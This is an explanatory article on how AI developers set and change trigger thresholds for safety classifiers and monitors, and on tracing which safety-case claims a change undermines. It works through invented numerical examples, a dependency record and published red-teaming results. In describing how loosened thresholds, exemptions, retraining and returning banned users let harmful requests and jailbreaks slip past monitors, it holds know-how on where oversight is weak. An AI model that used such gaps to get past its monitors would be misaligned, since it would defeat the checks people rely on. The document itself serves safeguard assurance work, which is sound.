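# Changing the trigger thresholds of AI safety classifiers and monitors, and re-validating the risk assessments that rest on them

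## What a trigger threshold sets, and what a risk assessment assumes about it

AI safety classifiers and monitors are programs that check an AI system's activity while it runs and intervene when something looks dangerous. A classifier usually checks what a user asks or what the model answers. A monitor may also check the actions of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools. Developers add these programs because users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Developers worry most about cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

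In most of these safeguards, a classifier gives each item a score, which is higher for items that look more suspicious, and the developer sets a threshold, the score at which the safeguard triggers. Raising the threshold loosens the safeguard because fewer items trigger it, and lowering the threshold tightens it. The threshold determines how often the safeguard interrupts harmless work, how much harmful material gets past it and how many cases go to human reviewers.

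### From a score to an action

The rule itself is short. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write it down for the probes that Google DeepMind built to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model already computes while it processes a prompt, so running one costs very little. It turns those numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the threshold τ (tau) turns the score into a yes or a no:

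decision = 1 if score > τ, otherwise 0

On a 1, the system can run a countermeasure instead of carrying on with the answer. (Whether a score exactly equal to τ counts makes no practical difference.)

One exchange can produce many scores. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), built at Anthropic, rescores an answer at every token, roughly every word fragment, and cuts the answer off as soon as one score passes the threshold. A long answer therefore has more chances to trigger it than a short one. Text that the user didn't write can also trigger a safety check. Anthropic tells users of Claude Opus 5 that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. For agents, OpenAI describes monitoring on its GPT-6 Astra model that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

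The developer decides what happens after a safeguard triggers separately from setting the threshold. The system may block the answer, let the exchange continue and alert a human reviewer, count the trigger against the account, or pass the request to a less capable model (a fallback). For example, Opus 5 can pass some flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an invented but realistic setup in which classifiers block and log each harmful request, and the developer suspends accounts that keep making suspicious ones. Users who carry on get a warning and then a ban. A human looks at the worst records and reports the user to the authorities.

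The system also has to stop the output once the classifier flags it. During tests of their prototype, Sharma and colleagues found a fault that let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the flag, and no choice of threshold would have fixed it.

Many systems combine several thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade in which a probe that takes little compute screens all traffic and passes anything above its threshold to a larger classifier, which helps decide whether to refuse. The cascade ran for a month as a shadow deployment on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%. Kramár and colleagues put two thresholds on a single probe. Scores below the lower one pass, scores above the upper one count as attacks, and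 a language model judges those in between. So "the threshold" of a deployed safeguard may be two or three numbers, and changing any of them can change the result.

### Counting what the safeguard does

Four rates describe a safeguard at a given threshold. The catch rate (also called recall or true positive rate) is the share of harmful items it fires on. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it fires on. The trigger rate is the share of all traffic it fires on, and precision is the share of triggers that are on harmful items. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate together are the operating point.

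Take an invented assistant that handles 10,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. With the threshold at 0.50, its classifier catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and falsely flags 0.10% of the harmless ones. One day then looks like this:

| | Classifier fires | Classifier does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
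| All | about 10,095 | about 9,989,905 | 10,000,000 |

The formula behind the bottom row is:

trigger rate = catch rate × share harmful + false-alarm rate × share harmless

The trigger rate is 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999, or about 0.101% of traffic. Precision is 95 divided by 10,095, so about 1 in 106 triggers is correct.

Nearly all of these triggers are false alarms because harmful exchanges are rare here, not because the classifier is terrible. When harm is this rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than catches. This also means that the trigger rate carries almost no information about the catch rate. If the classifier stopped catching anything harmful, daily triggers would fall from about 10,095 to about 10,000. Chance alone moves a count of that size by around 100 from one day to the next, so someone watching only the number of triggers would probably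 not notice.

Precision figures from test sets need the same care. *CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, reports 98.4% precision for a two-stage detector with a catch rate of 94.4% and a false-alarm rate of 14.8%. Its test set held 2,000 harmful requests and only 210 harmless ones. At the same operating point, the invented assistant would raise about 1.48 million false alarms a day, and only about one trigger in 15,700 would be correct. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the harmless test items were adversarial and ordinary users would presumably set off fewer alarms, but most of the drop in precision comes from the much smaller share of harmful requests in the assistant's traffic.

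The fast first stage of that detector also shows what moving a threshold does. At a threshold of 0.3, it catches 88.9% of harmful requests and falsely flags 6.7% of harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.2, without retraining, raises the catch rate to 95.5% but more than doubles the false alarm rate, to 16.2%.

Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, is 0.966. AUROC summarizes performance over every possible threshold, but a service runs at only one, usually one with very few false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore argues that AUROC does not indicate how much protection a detector gives at the low false-alarm rates that public services need. The paper recommends measuring the catch rate for each family of attacks under a strict limit on false alarms.

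An operating point also depends on the traffic it was measured on. Kramár and colleagues tested their main probe at one threshold on several kinds of material. It caught almost 98% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, but only about 58% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. It falsely flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. Cunningham and colleagues set two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a dataset of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%.

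Developers weigh false alarms against missed attacks in different ways when they set a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms, such as a rise of at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error. They gave a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack, and 2 to a false alarm on a harmless request that resembles an attack. Other weights would have given a different threshold, and the right weights cannot be determined from the data. For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic instead deliberately set the classifiers to fire on many requests it knew were likely harmless, a band it calls a safety margin.

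### What a risk assessment takes from the threshold

A risk assessment is a developer's documented judgement of how likely and how severe harm is with the safeguards in place. A safety case is a stricter form of risk assessment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Both documents depend on the threshold in three places, even when neither states its value.

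Most obviously, a risk assessment assumes that a certain amount of harm gets through. At a threshold of 0.50, the invented classifier misses 5 harmful exchanges a day, or about 1,825 a year. An assessor has to judge what those exchanges could lead to, and that judgement relies on a miss rate that holds only at 0.50.

The miss rate alone can make a safeguard look far stronger than it is, because attempts to evade it are not independent. If someone needed ten harmful answers, tried once for each, and had an independent 5% chance of success each time, the chance of getting all ten would be about one in ten trillion. In practice, a person who finds a phrasing that works can use it again, and a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a field, removes most of the protection at once. Assessors therefore also ask how long it takes to find one. Clymer and colleagues have a red team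 (people whose job is to defeat the safeguards) record how many harmful requests they get answered against the hours they work, with time added for each account ban, and then compare those hours with the time a would-be attacker might be willing to devote.

Red-teaming hours are evidence only about the safeguard that was attacked, at the threshold it used. Sharma and colleagues gathered their best-known result, more than 3,000 hours of attempts without a universal jailbreak, on a prototype that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, a rate too high for a commercial product. Their later version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but they evaluated it with automated tests and did not repeat the human exercise. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a published assessment of this type, describes a similar gap. In a public challenge against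 earlier classifiers, the four people who got answers to all eight questions needed 50 hours on average. The report warns that the production system might be less robust than this implies, partly because its classifiers were smaller and partly because the company was aiming for a lower false-alarm rate, which concerns the operating point. Cunningham and colleagues avoid most of the problem by reporting both the 0.05% flag rate and about 1,736 hours of red-teaming for the same production-grade design.

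Finally, the risk assessment depends on having enough people to review triggers. Blocking is automatic and scales with traffic, but human review does not. If the invented company sent every trigger to a reviewer and each took five minutes, reviewing the 10,095 daily triggers would take about 841 hours, or roughly 105 people working eight-hour shifts. If the company then lowered the threshold until the triggers doubled, it would need about 105 more reviewers to find at most 5 more harmful exchanges. Without them, the queue would grow or reviewers would start to skip cases, and a statement in the assessment such as "staff review every alert within a day" would no longer be true.

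These dependences interact. Anthropic's post about the prototype, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and investigating them more closely. With a higher threshold, the same person sets them off less often, so an investigation or a ban comes later or never. This makes evasion easier, but the miss rate does not measure that effect.

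### Two other things called a threshold

AI developers use "threshold" for at least two other things, sometimes in the same document.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, written into a company's safety policy, at which the company has to apply stronger protections to a model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one called CBRN-3, which a model reaches if it can significantly help people with a basic science background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI has its own scale, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) covers a recent case. The threshold in that headline concerns what Astra can do with the right tools and access,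 and changing a classifier's setting would not make the model less capable.

In its other use, "threshold" means the level of risk that a developer judges acceptable. Clymer and colleagues call this level T and define it as an amount of expected harm, such as deaths per year. Their hypothetical developer deploys only if the estimated risk stays below T. Real companies have found it hard to set a value for T. Anthropic's safeguards report states that nobody can yet make confident quantitative statements about the risk of catastrophe by this route. It uses a qualitative standard instead, which is to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them.

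A capability threshold determines whether a model needs strong safeguards. The classifier's threshold helps determine how much risk remains once those safeguards are running, and the developer compares the remaining risk with the acceptable level. Of the three, only the classifier's threshold is a setting in running software.

### A quick change and a slow assessment

An engineer can raise a threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 by editing one line in a configuration file, and the new value can be live within minutes. This is quicker than any other change to a classifier because it needs no new data or training. Retraining is also fast now. Anthropic's safeguards report gives 30 to 40 minutes for training a new classifier and one or two hours for evaluating it, though deployment can take days. Gathering evidence about evasion takes far longer. The prototype's 3,000 hours of red-teaming came from 183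 active participants over two months, and experts still had to work out what the results meant for the risk. So a company can spend weeks building an argument that relies on a threshold, then change the threshold in an afternoon, perhaps for a good reason such as many complaints about blocked homework questions. The software doesn't require anyone to revisit the argument, so the assessment on file may then describe a safeguard that the company no longer runs.

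## Finding every threshold change and the claims that rested on the old value

To check whether its risk assessment still describes its safeguards, a developer needs a list of every change that altered how often a safeguard fires on harmful or harmless material, and a list of every claim that relied on the earlier rates. The first list is hard to compile because many changes alter these rates while the threshold itself stays the same, for example at 0.50.

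### Changes to the number

A threshold change that applies to everyone is the easiest to find. Developers usually keep configuration files under version control, which records who changed each line and when, so an auditor can list every value the threshold has had.

A developer can also set a separate threshold for one product or group of customers. That value tends to be stored in a table of overrides, so someone who reads only the main file will still see 0.50. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post about users in distress, ChatGPT automatically blocks responses that its classifiers flag, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. OpenAI does not specify whether "stronger" means a lower threshold.

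An exemption switches the safeguard off for some customers, such as a security firm that needs to discuss attacks. It may appear only in a contract, an allowlist or a rule that routes traffic around the classifier. Suppose the invented company exempts customers who account for 2% of its traffic but produce 10 of the 100 daily harmful exchanges. The classifier then misses an average of 14.5 harmful exchanges a day instead of 5. Daily triggers fall only from about 10,095 to about 9,885, which is easy to mistake for normal variation in traffic.

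Developers usually loosen a safeguard because users complain about false alarms, reviewers cannot keep up, or running a large classifier on everything a cheaper one passes to it costs too much. They usually tighten it after a missed case. The record of a change should include the reason, which can help readers infer what was measured. For example, an engineer who raised the threshold to shorten the review queue quite possibly checked only the queue.

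OpenAI's 2025 post contains a rare public example of a threshold change prompted by missed cases. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and added, "We're tuning those thresholds so protections trigger when they should." Lowering a threshold compensates for scores that are too low, but it also blocks every harmless message with a similar score. Retraining the classifier might fix the scores themselves. OpenAI didn't give the old or new values or mention false alarms or new tests, so outsiders know why the thresholds changed and, presumably, in which direction, but not by how much.

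### Changes that leave the number alone

Retraining a classifier can shift its scores. If the threshold is 0.50 and the new version scores every exchange 0.05 lower, only exchanges that used to score above 0.55 will trigger it, so the developer has in effect raised the threshold to 0.55. AUROC would not reveal this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. In practice, retraining also reorders exchanges, so no threshold on the old classifier matches the new one, and the developer has to measure both rates again. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues updates its classifiers every 24 hours, so their scores could shift 365 times a year.

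Replacing the model that a classifier monitors can have a similar effect. A probe works with only one model, so a new model usually needs a new probe, whose scores aren't comparable to the old ones. A text classifier will keep running, but the answers it reads are now written differently. Even if it catches the same share of harmful answers, the ones it misses may be more dangerous if the new model is more capable.

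Changes in traffic can lower a classifier's catch rate without anyone at the company doing anything. Kramár and colleagues' probe was much worse at catching attacks rewritten as stories than attacks that used known jailbreaks. If stories grew from 5% to 30% of all attacks, the share caught by a probe with the same two catch rates would fall from about 96% to about 86%. Longer conversations may also leave more for the classifier to catch. OpenAI reported that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade over many messages.

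Adding a lightweight first stage limits which exchanges reach the main classifier. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges, and a new probe in front of it passes on 96% of them. Together they catch between 91% and 95%, depending on how much their misses overlap, while the classifier's threshold is still 0.50.

Finally, the developer can change what happens after a trigger. If the system starts logging exchanges that it used to block, the trigger rate stays the same but the user now gets the answer.

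OpenAI's rule for contacting the police is an example of a change at this stage. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers then banned it. OpenAI did not contact the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning, which its rule required for a referral. More than seven months later, Global News reported, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible "several months ago", so that a case could qualify even if the user never discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. According to the letter, OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if it discovered it today. The phrase "several months ago" probably places the change before the shooting, although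 the letter came after it.

A catch-rate test would count the June 2025 case as a success, because the automated system did flag the account. The change affected what staff did after an account was flagged. O'Leary does not mention any review of cases that staff had closed under the old criteria. A developer that lowers a bar like this has to decide whether to review those cases again. The letter also commits OpenAI to periodically assessing the thresholds of its automated violence detection, which are separate from the referral bar.

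Such a process has several thresholds, and changing any of them changes what a flag leads to. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag activity and trained reviewers who dismiss the case, ban the user or escalate. A limited number of cases are investigated in more depth, and the company notifies the police if the risk to others appears imminent and credible.

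An auditor looking for all these changes has to search in several places:

| Change | Where it shows |
|---|---|
| New threshold for everyone | Version history of the configuration file |
| Separate threshold for a product or customer group | Override tables and product settings |
| Exemption | Allowlists, contracts and routing rules |
| Retrained classifier | Log of classifier versions |
| New model behind the classifier | Release log |
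| Different traffic | No change record, only triggers and scores split by product, language and conversation length |
| New first stage | Deployment records, and a drop in the number of exchanges that reach the main classifier |
| Different action after a trigger | Enforcement rules and reviewers' instructions |

People forget to log changes, so it helps to keep a fixed set of labelled exchanges and run it through the whole safeguard after every release. If the share that triggers the safeguard moves, something has changed the operating point. This test can detect shifts caused by retraining or a new first stage, but it can detect those caused by a new model only if the developer also regenerates the answers in the set. It does not detect changes in traffic, because the set is fixed, or changes in enforcement, because they don't affect the scores.

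### The claims in an example safety case

The claims come next. Clymer and colleagues' invented developer sets out its argument as a tree, in which each claim rests on the ones indented beneath it. A threshold change can affect these parts of it:

- C0: The assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above T, the acceptable level of expected harm.
  - C2: Risk along the one pathway that matters stays below T, if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures.
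    - C2.1: The developer corrects a deployment within one month of seeing risk climb too high.
    - C2.2: Its evaluations put an upper bound on risk one month ahead.
      - C2.2.1: The main red-team evaluation does not overstate the safeguards.
        - C2.2.1.3: The safeguards in that evaluation are a conservative proxy for the deployed ones.
      - C2.2.2: The developer does not overstate how much time account bans cost an attacker.
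      - C2.2.3: The uplift model does not understate risk, given the evaluation results.
      - C2.2.4: The model also bounds the risk that would follow if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.
    - C2.3: The current estimate for one month ahead is below T.
  - C3: The safeguards stay in place or improve.

The classifier's threshold appears nowhere in the tree, but the evidence for C2.2.1.3, the claim about the proxy, depends on it. The developer argues that, apart from account bans, which it tests separately, the tested and deployed safeguards differ only in how often it retrains them on newly found jailbreaks. This is true only if both use the same threshold.

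In the main evaluation, the developer uses each red-team member's hours and answered requests to plot a curve of the effort needed to evade the safeguards. The developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer), then adds time for bans, combines the curves and extends them beyond the period it tested.

An uplift model turns the result into an estimate of harm. Its main formula is:

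risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The developer works out the risk with the protected assistant and subtracts the risk with no assistant at all. The difference is the uplift, which has to stay below T. (The paper's printed formula for the no-assistant case contains the unprotected assistant's success curve, apparently by mistake.)

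The safeguards affect p(t). If an attacker can make use of Q answers a day from an unprotected assistant, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the evasion time from the curve. The model assumes that the attacker makes the same progress, only later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

A simplified example shows how sensitive the answer can be. Suppose an attack needs 60 answers and an attacker can use three a day, so the work takes 20 days without safeguards. At a threshold of 0.50, the red team needs 100 days of evasion, which brings the total to 120 days. Without the assistant, the same attack takes 150 days. Attackers make 50 attempts a year, those who finish have a 10% chance of success, and a success kills 100 people on average. If everyone finished, the expected toll would be 500 deaths a year. But only 2% of attackers would keep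 going for 120 days and only 1% for 150 days, so the expected toll is 10 deaths a year with the assistant and 5 without it. The uplift is therefore 5 deaths a year, and the assistant passes if T is 20.

Now the company raises the threshold to 0.60, and evasion takes 40 days instead of 100. The whole attack takes 60 days, and 14% of attackers would keep going that long. The expected toll with the assistant rises to 70, and the uplift rises to 65, which is more than three times T. Halving the attack time multiplies the uplift by 13 because far more people will work on a project for two months than for four.

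Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. The direction of the effect is therefore much more reliable than its size.

### Tracing the damage from a higher threshold

An older safety engineering method, described in Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, divides this work into a damage phase followed by a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers notice a challenge to the safety case, identify which element of the argument it challenges, and trace the effects from there. In the recovery phase, they choose a repair and carry it out.

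The method uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram of claims, evidence and context (the conditions under which a claim holds, such as an aircraft's operating limits). Changing a piece of evidence calls into question the claims that rely on it and then the claims above those, while changing a piece of context affects the claim attached to it and everything underneath that claim.

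A threshold of 0.50 is context for a red-team result, but only if somebody wrote it down. Kelly and McDermid found that many safety cases leave assumptions implicit, so that recognising the effect of a change takes "a significant amount of detective work". In Clymer and colleagues' tree, tracing a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 goes like this:

1. The evidence for C2.2.1.3, that the tested safeguards are a conservative proxy, is now wrong. The tested and deployed safeguards differ in a second respect, and the deployed ones are weaker.
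2. C2.2.1, that the main evaluation does not overstate the safeguards, loses its support. The 100 days of evasion apply to 0.50, and nobody has measured the time at 0.60.
3. C2.2.2, on bans, survives in part. The developer has measured how long a banned person needs to get a new account, and a threshold change does not affect that. The number of bans does fall. If the company suspends accounts after five triggers and half of an attacker's prompts trigger the classifier, the suspension comes after about ten prompts. If only a quarter of them trigger it, it comes after about twenty.
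4. C2.2.3, on the uplift model, survives as worded, because it promises a conservative answer only for the evaluation results the developer puts in. If the developer keeps putting in 100 days, the model gives a risk estimate that is too low.
5. C2.2.4, on a sudden failure of the safeguards, needs another look, and so does C2.1, the one-month deadline. In the paper's example simulation, risk takes three months to pass T after a universal jailbreak appears, so a one-month response is fast enough. With weaker safeguards, attackers will have made more progress by the time the jailbreak appears, which leaves the developer less time.
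6. C2.2, the upper bound on future risk, no longer has valid evidence. C2.3, that the current estimate is below T, is false if the uplift has really gone from 5 to 65.
7. C3, that the safeguards stay in place or improve, fails straight away, because the developer has weakened one.
8. C0, the top claim, needs both C2 and C3. Someone defending the old assessment could point out that C2 applies only if the safeguards stay in place, so it remains true on a technicality. This doesn't rescue C0, because C3 has failed.

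The claims about the red team's skill and about how well the test requests match real misuse do not depend on the threshold, so the developer can keep them.

Banned users may also be able to return, which weakens the evidence on bans. O'Leary wrote that the Tumbler Ridge perpetrator had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the perpetrator's name became public, even though it had a system for detecting repeat violators. If returning is that easy, a ban delays users only briefly, whatever the threshold.

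The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe keeps red-teaming after release, but this reveals the effect of a threshold change only if the red team attacks a system with the current settings. A test copy that still runs at 0.50 will keep producing reassuring results. The one-month deadline for a correction doesn't help in that case, because it starts only when the developer notices that risk has risen.

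Tracing finds the claims that a change could damage, and somebody then has to check which ones it did. If a new red-team exercise at 0.60 still takes 95 days, the developer can replace the old result and keep most of the argument, but must still address its promise not to weaken anything. Kelly and McDermid also recommend recording the reason whenever an engineer decides that a change doesn't affect part of the argument, because a wrong decision can hide the rest of the damage.

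Lowering the threshold weakens different claims. At 0.40 the deployed classifier is stricter than the tested one, so the claim that the tested classifier is a conservative proxy still holds. Claims that rely on human review are more likely to fail. Kelly and McDermid describe how train drivers may come to cancel a warning buzzer by reflex if it sounds more often than necessary. The safety case's assumption that drivers act on the buzzer then fails, even though the train hasn't changed. Reviewers at the invented company already see only one real case in about 106 triggers, and with more false alarms they could easily start dismissing triggers without checking them.

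### Repairing the argument

Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the developer can weaken a requirement, restrict the context or produce more evidence. For the move to 0.60, weakening the requirement would mean accepting a higher T, which is hard to defend if the only reason is a long review queue. The company could restrict the context by using 0.60 only for customers whose identity it has checked, and making a separate argument about them. It could produce more evidence by red-teaming at 0.60. It can also go back to 0.50.

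Every repair is itself a change and needs the same tracing. Suppose the company keeps the threshold at 0.60 but suspends accounts after three triggers instead of five. This restores some of the lost protection against persistent attackers, but it also suspends more innocent users, whose appeals someone has to handle. Once a company has chosen a repair, Kelly and McDermid advise working down from the highest damaged claim and restating each claim until it matches the evidence again.

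Kelly and McDermid's worked example is a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, which has to respond in under five seconds. Engineers had calculated a worst case of 2.7 seconds and measured one of 2.4 seconds in tests. When they found a flaw in the calculation tool, the test result still supported the claim with plenty of time to spare. If they reran the calculation on a corrected tool and got 2.9 seconds, they would only have to restate one claim. Kelly and McDermid compare the margin between what the evidence shows and what the argument requires to a car's crumple zone, because the margin absorbs a change before it affects higher-level claims.

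An AI developer can build slack into a claim by stating a catch rate of 90% when tests show 95%. Independent evidence is harder to get. A red-team exercise and a catch-rate test aren't independent of each other if both used a threshold of 0.50, because raising the threshold undermines both results. Evidence about how often the model itself refuses harmful requests, measured with the classifier switched off, would still be valid.

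Kelly and McDermid warn that a GSN diagram also fails to show how one piece of evidence depends on another. For example, a staffing plan based on last month's trigger rate may support a different branch of the argument from the trigger log. Someone updating one would not see from the diagram that they should check the other.

### Marking evidence as out of date

Kelly and McDermid consider software support vital for all but trivial safety cases. Later researchers have tried to automate more of the search. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon (2014) propose automatically highlighting some effects of a change, including evidence that reflects an old design or old assumptions about how people use the system. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes GSN-IA, an algorithm that compares the old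 and new versions of a system, follows recorded links into the safety case and marks each element "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". These labels suit a threshold change. In the move to 0.60, the red-team result needs revising, the ban evidence needs rechecking and the evidence about the red team's skill can be reused.

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) express each piece of evidence as a measurable quantity or a logical formula. They tag it with terms such as "braking distance" or "false positive" so that engineers can search for everything a change might affect. Where software can evaluate the formula, it can also mark the evidence as invalid automatically. Their prototype deals with an automated factory vehicle that uses machine learning for emergency braking.

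One of their examples applies closely to classifiers. A safety case might claim that false alarms only make the vehicle less efficient and do not make it less safe. Written as a formula, the claim turns out to need a condition, which is that anything behind the vehicle keeps far enough back to stop when the vehicle brakes for no reason. AI developers may make the same claim about false alarms, and it needs a condition too:

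triggers per day × minutes per review ≤ reviewers × minutes per shift

At five minutes a review, 110 reviewers on eight-hour shifts can handle 10,560 triggers a day. A threshold of 0.50 produces about 10,095, which is within their capacity. If a lower threshold raises the false-alarm rate from 0.10% to 0.11%, there will be about 11,095 triggers a day, more than the reviewers can handle, and software could mark the claim about timely review as invalid the same day.

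Cheng and colleagues sort repairs by difficulty. If all the evidence still holds, the developer updates the stored values and closes the task, but may repeat some tests in case the argument has gaps. If some evidence fails, the developer tries to make it valid again, for example by collecting more data. If the argument no longer fits the system, people have to rebuild it. A threshold change will usually fall into one of the easier groups, while a switch from blocking requests to sending them to a weaker model may need a new argument about what that model can do.

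These tools have offered little help with thresholds in particular. Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, in *Safety Case Maintenance*, reviewed 26 approaches published between 2000 and 2020 and found that most flag more elements than a change affects. Fifteen find only the elements that a change touches directly and do not follow its effects through the argument. Only two estimate the size of the effect, and one of those works only for hardware failure rates. A threshold change is a change to a system parameter, which the review lists among the poorly supported types of change. The review found no approach that handles a changed assumption about the operating environment, which is how a shift in traffic would appear in a safety case. AI developers will therefore probably have to do much of the tracing by hand.

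Retraining makes the work harder. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) point out in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in training data will affect a model, so current practice calls for a full new assessment every time. They propose making the effort proportional to the change. The developer first reviews the assumptions in the safety case and builds live checks for them. For a speech recogniser trained on adults, for example, one check would detect non-adult voices. When a check fires or the developer wants to retrain, experts report on the likely impact, and the team repeats only the affected parts of the assessment.

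The idea borrows from transfer learning, in which engineers freeze most of a network and retrain the rest, and it makes sense if evidence about the frozen part stays valid. But Picardi and colleagues present an untested concept, and they acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for partly reassessing models that learn incrementally. A safeguard that takes in new jailbreaks every day looks a lot like that unsolved case. Moving the threshold of an unchanged classifier is much simpler, because every exchange keeps its old score.

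*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends identifying the evidence a change will need before making the change, since some of it may be hard to obtain afterwards. It also notes that machine-learning components are likely to need different evidence from other components. Applying the recommendation to a threshold means finding out, before the new value goes live, whether the red team can test it and whether the company has kept the scores it needs for comparison.

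### A dependency record for the example assistant

A developer can do most of this with a one-page record, if it fills the record in while people still remember why they chose the threshold. The record below is for the invented assistant, whose output classifier is at version 12 and has a threshold of 0.50 for all customers, with no exemptions. The classifier blocks and logs each output that triggers it and sends the output to a reviewer. The company suspends an account after five triggers.

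| What depends on 0.50 | Test evidence | Claims supported | Owner | Re-open when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges | 2,000 labelled harmful exchanges, scored with version 12 | C2.2.1.3, conservative proxy | Classifier lead | The threshold, classifier, first stage or guarded model changes, or the catch rate on the test set drops below 94% |
| Getting 60 harmful answers takes 100 days of evasion | Red-team exercise at 0.50 | C2.2.1, main evaluation | Red-team lead | The threshold rises for any customer, anyone gets an exemption, or someone reports a universal jailbreak |
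| Repeated attempts lead to a suspension | Red team's trigger counts, and a separate test of how fast banned people return | C2.2.2, cost of bans | Account enforcement lead | The threshold rises, the five-trigger rule changes, or banned users return faster than in the test |
| 110 reviewers can handle about 10,095 triggers a day | One week of logs and timed reviews | Staff review every alert within a day | Review manager | Triggers pass 10,560 a day, staff numbers drop below 106, or reviews average more than five minutes |
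| The uplift is 5 deaths a year, against a limit of 20 | Uplift model run with 100 days of evasion | C2.2 and C2.3, then C2 and C0 | Risk assessment lead | The catch-rate, red-team or suspension row re-opens |
| Safeguards stay in place or improve | Change log | C3 | Head of safeguards | Anyone loosens a safeguard, including by exemption or by a weaker action after a trigger |

The owners are listed by job title because people move on, and each owner should be able to stop a change until someone has dealt with their row. The company set the limit at a 94% catch rate because it judged that its argument would still hold if the classifier missed six harmful exchanges a day instead of five.

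Suppose an engineer now proposes raising the threshold to 0.60. The red-team and uplift rows need new results, so the classifier lead has to measure the catch rate again, and the enforcement lead has to check how many prompts an attacker could send before a suspension. The review manager can leave the staffing row unchanged, because a higher threshold on the same classifier cannot produce more triggers from the same traffic. The manager should write that reason next to the decision. The head of safeguards has to decide whether the company can keep its promise in C3 or must reword it.

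Nobody could do these steps by hand for a classifier that changes every 24 hours. The company would have to automate the check in the catch-rate row and agree in advance on a range of results for which the other rows don't need another review.

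## Estimating what the new threshold will catch, miss and send to review

Once a developer knows which claims depend on a threshold, it can estimate how a new value would affect them. It usually does this in order of increasing effort, first re-scoring stored examples, then testing the new setting on live traffic without acting on its flags, then splitting the results by group, and finally working out how many reviewers it would need.

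Suppose the invented company wants to raise its threshold from 0.50 to 0.80, a bigger step than the move to 0.60 considered earlier. Its 110 reviewers can barely keep up with about 10,095 triggers a day, and users keep complaining about blocked questions.

### Re-scoring stored exchanges

The company already has classifier scores for the 2,000 labelled harmful exchanges in its test set, so it only has to count how many are above the new threshold of 0.80. The classifier catches 1,900 at the old threshold and 1,700 at the new one, so the catch rate drops from 95% to 85%, with a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points on the lower figure.

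Someone should then read the 200 exchanges that the classifier would newly miss. The change does less harm than one would expect from the ten-point drop if most of them are vague or borderline, and more if they include working instructions.

Companies often label the exchanges that reviewers have seen, which are mostly ones that triggered the classifier. A test set built only from exchanges that triggered it would overstate the catch rate. At 0.50 the rate would come out at 100%, because the test set leaves out everything the classifier missed. At 0.80 it would come out at about 89% (85 out of 95) instead of the true 85%. The company also needs harmful examples from other sources, such as red-team exercises and user reports.

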